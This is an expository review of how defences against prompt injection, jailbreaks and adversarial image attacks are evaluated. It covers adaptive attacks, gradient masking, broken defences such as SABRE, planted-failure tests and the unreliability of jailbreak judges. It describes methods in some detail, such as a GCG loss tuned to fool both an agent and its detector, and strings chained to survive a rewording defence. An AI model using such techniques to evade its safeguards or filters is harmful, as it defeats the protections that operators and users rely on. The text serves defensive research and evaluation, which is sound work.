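The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a useless defence tested this way would have appeared perfect. The search attack succeeded on 75% of tasks against the same undefended model. A near-zero attack success rate on a benchmark may therefore be due to an old attack or a strong model rather than the defence. To find out what a defence adds, its designer has to test the undefended model with a strong attack.

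Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. That fits the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro better than those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The difference is too large to be explained by the sample of 80 tasks, although the results of a random search also vary between runs. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger attack budget would raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini.

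PIGuard reduced the attack success rate for both assistants, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that set an assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail on most of the tasks. According to the programme of USENIX Security 2026, the conference that accepted the paper, nine of the fourteen authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies sell the kind of model under attack, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the failures.

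### People against programs

Programs find adversarial pictures much better than people do, but in computer security generally, people have mostly invented the attacks, with programs helping. Language models resemble the rest of computer security. Nasr and colleagues compared their search attack with the human competitors on 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, defence and model. The search succeeded on 69% of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded on every scenario.

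This doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. Several hundred people might try a scenario, while the search was run on it once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times would improve its results considerably, because they vary a lot between runs.

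The competitors also lacked information that an adaptive attacker should have. They knew the models only by pseudonyms and weren't told that a defence might be present. Their success therefore counts against the defences, since people who had read the papers would probably have done at least as well.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded gives a different impression. On a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON and 11.1% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition paid $200 for the shortest successful injection in each challenge, so people who had already won kept submitting shorter versions, which count as extra successes. The success rate per submission depends heavily on who is submitting and why, so it is a poor measure of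 what a determined attacker could do.

### Attacks tailored to eight defences of agents

Nasr and colleagues mostly used the same few attackers on every defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) matched the attack to the defence more closely in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 cases of planted text meant to make an *agent*, a language model that can use tools, do something harmful or pass on private data. Their agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attacker had full access to the agent and the defence.

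Against a detector, for example, they extended GCG to pursue two goals at once:

$$L=-\alpha\log P(\text{agent starts the attacker's command})-(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{detector answers ``safe''})$$

The attack searches for a string that makes *L* small, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each goal counts. One detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught only 1% of the new ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent. Another defence rewords incoming text, which usually destroys the odd-looking strings that GCG produces. To get past this defence, Zhan and colleagues first found a string that took control of the agent, then a second string that made the rewording model output the first.

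All eight defences failed in more than half of the cases. The new attacks also succeeded more often than the original attacks had against agents with no defence, where the success rates were 56% for Vicuna and 9% for Llama. The defences are very unlikely to have made the Llama agent several times easier to attack. The original attacks were ordinary written instructions, while the new ones added strings optimised with full access to the model, so much of the increase comes from a stronger attack and would probably have appeared without any defence. The experiment shows that the defences fail, but not how much of the failure comes from tailoring the attack to each one.

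### When the adaptive attack does worse

Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of adapting by testing three automated attacks against eight defences of Gemini 2.0. In the non-adaptive test, they used each attack to develop injections against the undefended model, then tried those injections on the defended one. In the adaptive test, they used the same attack to develop injections against the defended model. The adaptive version did better in 15 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, tied in one, and did worse in eight.

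For each defence, the table shows the share of test conversations in which the most successful of the three attacks got the assistant to pass on a user's passport number.

| Defence of Gemini 2.0 | Injections developed without the defence | Injections developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording the incoming text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
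| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Second model sees incoming text and response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Second model sees user's request and response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptive attacks got past a second model checking the incoming text about 15% of the time, while injections that weren't designed against that defence got through 68% of the time. A tester who ran only the adaptive attacks would have overestimated the defence. Shi and colleagues suspect something like gradient masking, in which the defended system gave the optimiser poor feedback. They didn't prove this, and chance also affects the attacks, but the pattern matches thermometer encoding, where examples transferred from another network did more damage than the designers' own white-box attack.

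Under the definition used for image classifiers, an adaptive attacker knows the defence and can still try the old injections first, so they can't do worse than a non-adaptive attacker. Shi and colleagues use "adaptive" more narrowly, to mean running a general-purpose optimiser against the defended system without redesigning the optimiser. The search attack that beat MELON on 76% of tasks was adaptive in this narrower sense, and it reached 95% only after it was given MELON's design.

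Other researchers define "adaptive" differently. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reserves the word for an attacker who knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and has up to ten rounds of queries, but can't see any model weights. A claim that a defence survived "adaptive" attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what the attacker knew, what feedback it received and how many tries it had.

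Two defences in the table held up fairly well in both tests: a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the incoming text, and a second model that sees the user's request and the assistant's response but never the attacker's text. Shi and colleagues caution that these defences probably suit the simple attacks in their tests, which needed the assistant to issue only one extra command. A blanket warning would also hinder users who want the assistant to share their details with someone they trust.

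### Newer models and later tests

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) have since tested newer models in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees each response and changes its approach, while the defender starts afresh every time. With the opening message alone, 0–1% of attacks succeed. Over all 15 rounds, 8.3–19.0% succeed, depending on the defending model.

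Much of that increase could come from having more tries. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 14%, which is within the range Jain and colleagues report. Comparing one round with 15 shows that repeated attempts succeed more often, but a tester would need 15 unadapted attempts as a control to measure what the attacker gains by changing its approach.

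In this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Attackers also found different weaknesses, so three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tested existing defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the highest success rate against each was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates Nasr and colleagues measured. The models and test cases differ, so the gap could be due to a weaker attack or a harder test. The paper also proposes its own defence,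 which creates an incentive to look for failures in others.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, using a persistent automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to jailbreaks, because code can check for a known secret much more easily than for a harmful answer. A different attacker might also succeed where this one failed.

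The lowest success rates come from a recent Gemini model with the protections that Google's cloud service adds. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a ready-made attack beat Gemini Flash 3.6 on 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and an adaptive attack limited to 25 queries beat it on 6. That difference could easily be chance. Both rates are far below those for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. When Nasr and colleagues attacked that model without any defence, half of the successful searches took at most 13 queries.

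### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue more cautiously than their title, which claims that the field "is not making any progress". They say the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, which makes progress harder to detect, and they warn that another decade of work may achieve little. Two of the four, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the re-test of twelve defences and on the 2020 re-test of image defences, so the three papers' conclusions are not independent.

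Rando and colleagues answer several opposing views. One is that research looks less successful because it has dropped the artificial limits used for images and moved on to real problems. They largely accept this, but they think the change has left researchers unable to compare results.

Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial pictures, because the forbidden answers are the same whatever the user types. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also doubt defences that look for signs of harmful behaviour inside the model, since similar detectors for adversarial pictures failed.

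Some companies rely on layers of filters and keep the details secret, which may lower the risk enough in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a system whose design is hidden. They also say that security has suffered before when companies kept researchers away.

The hardest objection to answer is that newer models are more difficult to attack, which the results for Gemini Flash 3.6 support. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but they separate average cases from the worst case and see hardly any improvement in the worst case. The evidence above partly supports both sides. An attacker with 25 queries now usually fails against a well-protected model, which matters to most users. But the same attacker still got through 6 times in 80, and a better one might do so more often.

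They propose that researchers state whether a paper is meant to expose a real danger or to advance understanding. A paper that exposes a danger can be useful even if "harmful" has no exact definition. To advance understanding, they recommend working on small, formally defined problems, as the field did with ℓ∞ limits on changes to images. They admit that these problems may also be hard, since robustness to tiny changes in images is still unsolved after ten years.

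## Did the attack fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak?

One attack beat Gemini Flash 3.6, a well-protected assistant, on only 6 of 80 scenarios. Either the assistant is hard to beat or the attack is poor, and we can't tell which from that figure alone. Doctors have the same problem with a negative test result, so they find out how often the test misses the disease in patients who certainly have it. Researchers can check an attack in a similar way, by comparing its results under different settings and running it on models they know to be weak.

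### Results that cannot be right

If one attacker can do everything another can and more, its attack should do at least as well. Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. recommend several checks of this kind. If the more capable attacker does worse, at least one of the attacks is weaker than it should be.

An attacker who may take many steps could always stop after one, so an iterative attack such as PGD should beat a single-step attack. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck partway, or its steps are too large. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on one image after every step. The loss should mostly move in the direction the attacker wants, and if it doesn't, smaller steps may help.

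Raising the perturbation limit should never lower an attack's success rate, because a limit of 8/255 allows every picture that 4/255 does. With no limit, the success rate should reach 100%, since the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else.

An attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so gradient attacks should beat attacks that use only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this for each picture, because an average can hide pictures on which only the output-based attack succeeded. Random search is a crude version of the same test. If 100,000 random points around a picture include an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD isn't working properly on that picture.

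If doubling the number of steps raises an attack's success rate, the attack hadn't finished. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. A broken attack can also pass this check. If the gradient is zero, PGD never moves the image from its starting point, so the result is the same after 1,000 steps as after 100.

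### A success rate that will not rise

Suppose a tester runs PGD against a new defence on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, ten from each class, and gets the made-up results below. The classifier mislabels 12 of the pictures without any attack, and the tester counts those as successes for the attack.

| Perturbation limit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 2/255 | 12% |
| 8/255 | 14% |
| 32/255 | 13% |
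| 128/255 | 15% |

The defence appears to have 86% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the attack is too weak to support that figure. A limit of 128/255 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same solid grey. The classifier can give that grey picture only one label, which is right for at most ten of the 100 pictures. So at least 90 pictures have an adversarial example within the limit, and the attack missed at least 75 of them. The attack also succeeded slightly less often at 32/255 than at 8/255, which can't happen if it works properly.

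The likely cause is gradient masking. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is zero, the pixel doesn't move, and if the gradient is mostly noise, the steps mostly cancel. In both cases, raising the limit barely helps the attack, so its success rate stays close to the 12% of pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack.

The attack's code or settings could also be at fault. The code might limit the perturbation to 8/255 even when the tester sets a larger limit. Or the tester might have forgotten to increase the step size, and ten steps of 2/255 can't move a pixel by more than 20/255. To rule these out, the tester can run the same code on an undefended classifier. If the attack succeeds 100% of the time there, the defence is probably interfering with it. The tester can then try adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier against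 the defended one. If they succeed more than 14% of the time at 8/255, gradient masking is the best explanation.

An attack's failure at 8/255 is poor evidence that there are few adversarial examples there if the attack also misses them at 128/255, where nearly every picture has one. But there may still be few at 8/255, so the flat success rate doesn't prove that the defence is weak there.

### SABRE, a published example

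SABRE processes each input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. A top computer security conference accepted it in 2024, and its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of trouble in the designers' own results. The designers reported about 93% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. On recordings of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 91% under a single-step attack and 96% under 20 steps of PGD.

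These signs were easy to see. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and a screenshot of the paper, and told it where to look, GPT-4 identified both the accuracy at 0.5 and the improvement under attack.

The cause was one line of code, in which SABRE's designers applied BPDA, which replaces a component's gradient with an approximation, to a component that already had a useful gradient. When Carlini removed the replacement, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The designers then released three more versions, and he broke those too. The second version contained a rounding function whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so its gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. In the third, another rounding step made the gradient zero, and the model appeared to have 90% accuracy until Carlini left that step out while searching for adversarial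 examples. In the fourth, the PGD attack raised accuracy to 100%. He reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

### Planting a failure on purpose

Comparisons between attacks reveal a weak attack only if its results look wrong. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a more direct test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial example that is known to exist. They think readers should be able to reject an evaluation without first breaking the defence, just as they can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line without showing that the theorem is false.

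Their test works on one picture at a time, and for most defences it goes as follows:

1. Remove the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into a score for each label. Leave everything else unchanged, so that whatever makes the defence hard to attack is still there.
2. Make 999 randomly altered versions of the picture inside the perturbation limit, and one version exactly at the limit.
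3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original picture and the 999 versions, and a second label to the version at the limit. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the defence's original attack on this new model and record whether it finds any allowed picture with the second label. At least one exists, because the tester has just planted it.
5. Try random pictures within the limit, about as many as the attack tried, to see how hard the planted failure is to find by luck.

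Zimmermann and colleagues did this for 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. An attack's score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and the attack needs a score of 0.95 to pass. The comparison with random search matters because the tester can make the test easier or harder, for example by changing how close the planted picture lies to the boundary between the two labels. If random search succeeds almost as often as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

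For defences that use a detector, the test has two runs. In the first, the detector accepts the planted picture. In the second, the detector rejects it, and the attack must find a picture that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first run but should struggle with the second.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, so Zimmermann's team looked more closely at the remaining two. The attack on the first found the planted failure on only 4% of pictures, a score of 0.04. Its code let some of the model's internal settings change during the attack. With those settings fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence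 used a detector that its designers' attack had ignored, and that attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 in two runs. A new attack designed to get past the detector as well scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

As argued earlier, how much a failed attack counts depends on how likely it was to beat a weak defence, and these scores help to estimate that. Suppose again that a new defence has a 90% chance of being breakable. If we treat an attack's score as its chance of beating a breakable defence, the 90% falls only to 89.6% when an attack that scores 0.04 fails, but to about 8% when one that scores 0.99 fails. These figures are very rough, since a real adversarial example may be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

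Breaking a defence is sometimes easier than passing the test. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences in the set failed it. A low score therefore doesn't count against a successful attack, because anyone can check its adversarial examples. It only weakens the case for a defence that the attack failed to beat.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-failure test. In the evaluation of EMPIR, a voting defence, the attack itself worked, but the designers had set it to move pictures away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. On pictures the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't catch this because its new model always labels the original picture correctly. In the other evaluation, the test was too easy, because random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

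All thirteen defences were weaker than their designers claimed, so eleven failures out of thirteen is weak evidence of how often published evaluations in general are flawed.

### Finding out why an attack failed

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six ways a gradient attack can go wrong, with an automatic check for each.

| Problem | How to detect it | Usual repair |
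|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average under tiny random changes | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Discarded success | An earlier step fooled the model but the final picture doesn't | Keep the best picture found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the loss's total range | Take more steps or larger ones |
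| Wrong target | The attack fools a stand-in for the defence but not the defence itself | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no perturbation limit | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in the four most widely used Python attack libraries all returned the last picture and discarded any earlier one that had fooled the model.

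They repeated the original evaluations of seven defences that they already knew to be overrated, using 100 pictures for each. At least one check flagged a problem with each evaluation. After they repaired the attacks, the defences' accuracy fell from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. No check flagged the evaluation of an undefended model, which scored 0%, or of an adversarially trained one, which scored 48%, so the checks don't flag every evaluation.

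The 9% figure was for k-Winners-Take-All, and two of the checks still raised alarms after the repairs. Those alarms were correct, because the attack that Tramèr and colleagues had designed for this defence had already reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

Pintor and colleagues then looked at six newer defences, most of them from a public ranking of robust classifiers. For all six, the attack without a perturbation limit failed on at least two of ten pictures. They conclude that the reported accuracy might be unreliable. This is a reason to test the six again, but it is weak evidence that any of them is overrated at a limit of 8/255, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original picture may still search well close to it.

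### Controls for language models

Most of these checks rely on gradients or on a limit to how far the input may change, and attacks on language models often have neither. But Carlini and colleagues also recommend running the attack on targets it should be able to defeat, a check that works for any kind of attack.

The first such target is the same model without the defence. An attack that fails there too, as the fixed injection template did on GPT-5 Mini, gives no information about the defence. Removing the defence's components one at a time helps in the same way. In the second version of SABRE, the designers rounded every pixel of a handwritten digit to 0 or 1, and Carlini's attack succeeded only 21% of the time. That result is unimpressive because rounding alone had held attacks to 13% in a 2017 paper.

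The second target is a defence that others have already broken. Someone with a new prompt-injection defence could run their attack on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with the same number of queries. If the attack does much worse than the 95% to 99% that Nasr and colleagues reached against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is probably too weak to show much about the new defence. The comparison should use the same assistant, because some assistants resist injections better than others without any defence.

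The third target is a model that the tester has weakened on purpose, as in the planted-failure test. The idea isn't specific to images, but the planted weakness must be one that a good attacker could find. If the tester made the assistant obey anyone who typed a specific string of 20 random tokens, a harmful input would exist, but no attack would find it except by reading the tester's code. A fairer version might train the assistant to obey instructions written in a certain style, so that an attacker who got close would see some improvement.

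It also makes sense to test the scoring by putting the attacker's command into the user's own request. The assistant should carry it out, and the scoring program should record a success. If the program doesn't, perhaps because the assistant has no tool for sending email, then no injection could have counted as a success either.

The comparisons between attacks can also be adapted to text. An attacker with 800 queries should do at least as well as one with 25, and injections designed against a defence should do at least as well as old ones. Old injections did better against one of the Gemini defences than those designed for it, so Shi and colleagues suspected that their optimiser was getting poor feedback.

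These controls matter more when the attacker can see little of the system. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) argues that badly chosen attack settings make defences look stronger than they are, and that the problem is worse for attackers who see only the model's final decisions and know nothing about any filters in front of it. Most people who attack a commercial chatbot are in that position.

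### Defences that make random choices

Randomness in a defence weakens several of these checks at once. It makes gradients noisy, so PGD may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Gradient-free attacks, which should reveal this, also do badly against randomised models, according to Carlini and colleagues. Randomness can also interfere with the planted-failure test. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip a few pictures for Mixup Inference, probably because its random blending kept the new last layer from separating the two groups perfectly.

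Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the defence's random choices to a single value and attacking that version. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, and they think the attack is probably broken. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate starts to fall.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether randomness was protecting three defences that add random noise to a picture. They made versions of these defences that reuse the same noise every time. The first defence classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. With five or more copies, its fixed version was as robust as the random one. The second defence behaved almost identically in both versions.

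The third, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. It scored 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. But the 21-point gap between one pattern and fresh noise may exist because fresh noise protects the model, or only because it disrupts the attack. An attacker can easily average over three patterns, so a stronger attack might well lower the score of the three-pattern version.

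Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed to try again. If a defence labels an altered picture correctly with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it does so on all of *N* independent tries is

$$p^{N}$$

If a random defence has a 95% chance of withstanding each try, its chance of withstanding every try falls to about 36% after 20 tries and below 1% after 100. A fixed defence with the same average accuracy gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues found that the random version of the majority-vote defence was less robust than the fixed one against an attacker who kept resubmitting the same picture.

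Testers therefore have to say what they count as a success. A strict tester might count a picture only if it fools the defence ten times out of ten, while Lucas and colleagues' attacker needs to succeed only once. In ten tries, a picture that fools a defence half the time has a 0.1% chance of meeting the strict standard and a 99.9% chance of meeting the looser one. Either standard can be suitable, depending on the attacker. A spammer who can resend a message needs only one success, while someone who gets a single attempt wants a picture that nearly always works.

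### What passing every check leaves open

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They aren't necessary because some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, didn't satisfy all of them. Many items also apply only to certain defences. For example, advice about randomness doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no random choices.

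Satisfying every item on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues isn't sufficient to show that a defence is strong, because a useless defence could probably do the same. They drew up the list from past mistakes, including only advice that would have exposed the flaw in several broken evaluations, and they expected the common mistakes to change. They warn readers not to follow the list without thinking, but few designers seem to have followed it even unthinkingly. Pintor and colleagues say that designers mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 all came out after the list did.

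An attack can pass all the sanity tests and still be too weak to test the defence properly. Reaching 100% success with no limit on the perturbation shows that the attack can find adversarial examples when they are plentiful, but there may be only a few within a limit of 8/255. Comparing attacks exposes a weak one only if another is stronger, so the comparison won't reveal a problem if they all fail for the same reason.

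The defence with a separate detector for each label came close to this, because its gradients were usable and the only fault was the loss its designers chose for their attack. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which removes the bugs people know how to look for but can't show that no others remain.

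## When does a successful attack show less than it seems to?

A successful attack disproves one claim about one system, and anyone with the system can check the result. It takes separate evidence to show that the idea behind the defence is bad or that an attacker gained something dangerous, though readers often draw such conclusions from the attack alone.

### Attacks outside the threat model

Tramèr and colleagues attacked each of the thirteen defences they studied under the threat model its designers had claimed. If an attack had gone outside that threat model, the designers could have replied that they never promised to stop it.

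The same attack can be a break of one defence but not of another, depending on which attacks the designers claim their defence resists. An *embedding-space* attack directly changes the lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. Attackers can do this if they run the model on their own computer, but not by typing into a chatbot. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes how two other researchers made three changes to the embedding-space attack that the designers of Circuit Breakers had used in their own tests, and then succeeded every time. That was a break, because the designers had claimed to resist attacks of this kind. Derya and Sunar also propose their own detector, which they test only against attacks made through the text of a prompt. A successful embedding-space attack on it would be informative but not a break, and they leave open whether one would succeed.

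Designers sometimes narrow a threat model after an attack has broken their defence. SABRE's designers told Carlini that attacks without gradients, and tests with random noise, fell outside their threat model because they considered only gradient-based attackers. He replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss. A threat model limits what the attacker knows and can do, so it can't exclude a method that needs less knowledge or access than it allows.

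SABRE's developers also told Carlini that it was meant to resist only the attacks in their paper, not future ones. If so, no new attack could break it, but the claim would be worth very little. Carlini says that hundreds of papers already meet that standard, and that the SABRE paper did not limit its claim in this way.

### A broken implementation and the idea behind it

SABRE tries to filter adversarial noise out of an input and reconstruct a clean version for the classifier. Carlini doesn't describe this method because his attacks don't depend on it, and each of his four breaks needed only a one-line change to the code. The attacks refute what the designers claimed for that code, but they give much less evidence about whether filtering could help.

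It isn't clear which code produced the published results. After the first break, the designers said that their release had accidentally left out a rounding step, which the paper had not mentioned. They later said that their fourth release, which had no rounding, matched the original experiments. These statements contradict each other. According to Carlini, the fourth release can't have produced the paper's figures either, because the standard attack raised its accuracy to 100% where the paper reported 93%. So nobody outside the project can be sure of having attacked the original system. This doesn't help the designers much, since nobody can check their claim for that system either.

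A flaw in SABRE's idea also wouldn't by itself explain the 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. SABRE's classifier had gone through adversarial training, which alone should leave more than 40% accuracy at a limit of 8/255. The attack used in training was probably too weak, as it was for k-Winners-Take-All. The designers say they trained with only 7 steps of PGD instead of 40, and on handwritten digits their version of plain adversarial training failed against more than 70% of attacks, when the usual figure is 11%. The faulty gradient may have weakened the training attack further. A corrected SABRE, retrained with a working attack, might do about as well as adversarial training alone. Nobody seems to have tried this, and Carlini didn't need to, because the designers had claimed that SABRE did much better than adversarial training alone.

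Tramèr and colleagues say that they don't mean to call the techniques they defeated worthless, and that some versions may well improve robustness. But they want anyone who claims such an improvement to support it with a strong adaptive test. They are right to ask for this, because a technique with a bug in every published version has no evidence in its favour, even if it also has little against it.

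We learn more about the idea behind a defence when an attack defeats something that idea depends on. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All succeeded despite the jumps in the network's output that were supposed to protect it, so fixing a line of code wouldn't have saved the defence. The first attack on SABRE, by contrast, only removed an unnecessary approximation from the designers' test.

### Successes that are not real

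A judge model usually decides whether a jailbreak worked, and it may count a failed attack as a success or miss a real one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with the majority votes of human raters on 596 responses. The raters agreed with 83.5% of the harmful verdicts from a classifier trained for the job (its *precision*), and the classifier caught 97.4% of the responses that the raters called harmful (its *recall*). Three chat models acting as judges had similar or better precision, between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

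Suppose an attack produces 100 responses, 40 of them harmful, and the judges are as accurate as they were in that comparison. The success rate would be about 47% according to the trained classifier, and would range from about 3% to about 30% according to the chat models.

If people label a sample of the responses, a tester can correct the reported rate:

$$\text{true rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

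Multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision removes the false successes, and dividing by its recall adds back the real successes it missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends reporting both precision and recall but correcting only for precision. That works for the trained classifier, whose measured rate falls from 47% to 39%. It doesn't help with the worst chat model, whose rate would fall from 3% to about 2% when the true rate is 40%.

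The sample has to come from the experiment itself, because a judge's accuracy varies from one setting to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four judges against 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four models, and finds that on average they do only slightly better than chance. Part of the reason is that people labelled only responses that another judge had already called harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Still, a reported success rate counts the flagged responses, so errors on those responses matter most.

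Some attacks profit from these errors without trying to. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge finds most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *N* tries is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If the judge's false positive rate *f* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.1% for a single try, 63% for 1,000 tries and above 99.99% for 10,000. At 10,000 tries, a model that never said anything harmful would almost always appear to fail. Real errors aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that Best-of-N benefits disproportionately from judge errors.

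The judge may be right that the model complied with a request even when the answer is useless. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled responses by whether the model complied, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run. The paper cites other research that found a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks gave invented or impractical instructions. Such answers refute a developer's claim that the model will refuse, but not a claim only that users can't learn anything dangerous from it.

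An attack sometimes counts as a success only because the attacker's own text contains the forbidden output. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker had to make a model protected by StruQ print a particular phrase instead of doing its task. The reinforcement-learning attacker learned to write the phrase many times in its own text, because the model tended to echo it. This scored highly but showed little about the defence, which is one reason the researchers checked their successes by hand. A tester could also repeat the phrase in harmless text that contains no instructions, to see whether the scoring program counts echoes as successes.

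Definite actions are easier to score, but in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the automatic check still sometimes made mistakes, and human judges had to settle appeals. Their main figures also count an attack as successful if the assistant carried out the attacker's task but neglected the user's, which an attentive user might notice.

### When the filter resembles the judge

A judge's errors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a defence uses a model to block harmful responses, and a researcher uses the same model as the judge. The model has already classified every response that gets past the filter as harmless, so the measured attack success rate is 0% however harmful those responses are.

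The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the filter and the judge are merely similar. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful responses and the filter misses 20, a true success rate of 20%. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful responses, independently of the filter, would report 16%. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the filter might miss 15 of the 20 and report 5%. An adaptive attack makes this worse because it searches for responses that the filter misses.

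Overlap between filters and judges is probably common, since they do the same job and often learn from similar examples. Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, belongs to a family of models that developers also use as filters.

An attack that learns from a judge's scores may learn to fool the judge instead of the defended model. When Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO and Circuit Breakers with reinforcement learning, part of the attacker's score came from the HarmBench classifier, the judge supplied with the benchmark on which they then measured success. In such cases, checking by hand is the main protection against counting false successes.

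### What one failure leaves unknown

Even a genuine success doesn't show how common harmful inputs are. Whether an assistant obeys one planted text in a hundred or one in a billion, an attacker who finds one that works has beaten it. The number of queries an attack needs gives a rough idea of how rare such texts are. Nasr and colleagues report that their successful searches against GPT-5 Mini took a median of 58 queries with no defence and 73.5 with Spotlighting. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the medians were 13 and 14. These figures leave out the searches that failed, so they understate the difficulty, but they suggest that Spotlighting made working injections only slightly rarer for Gemini.

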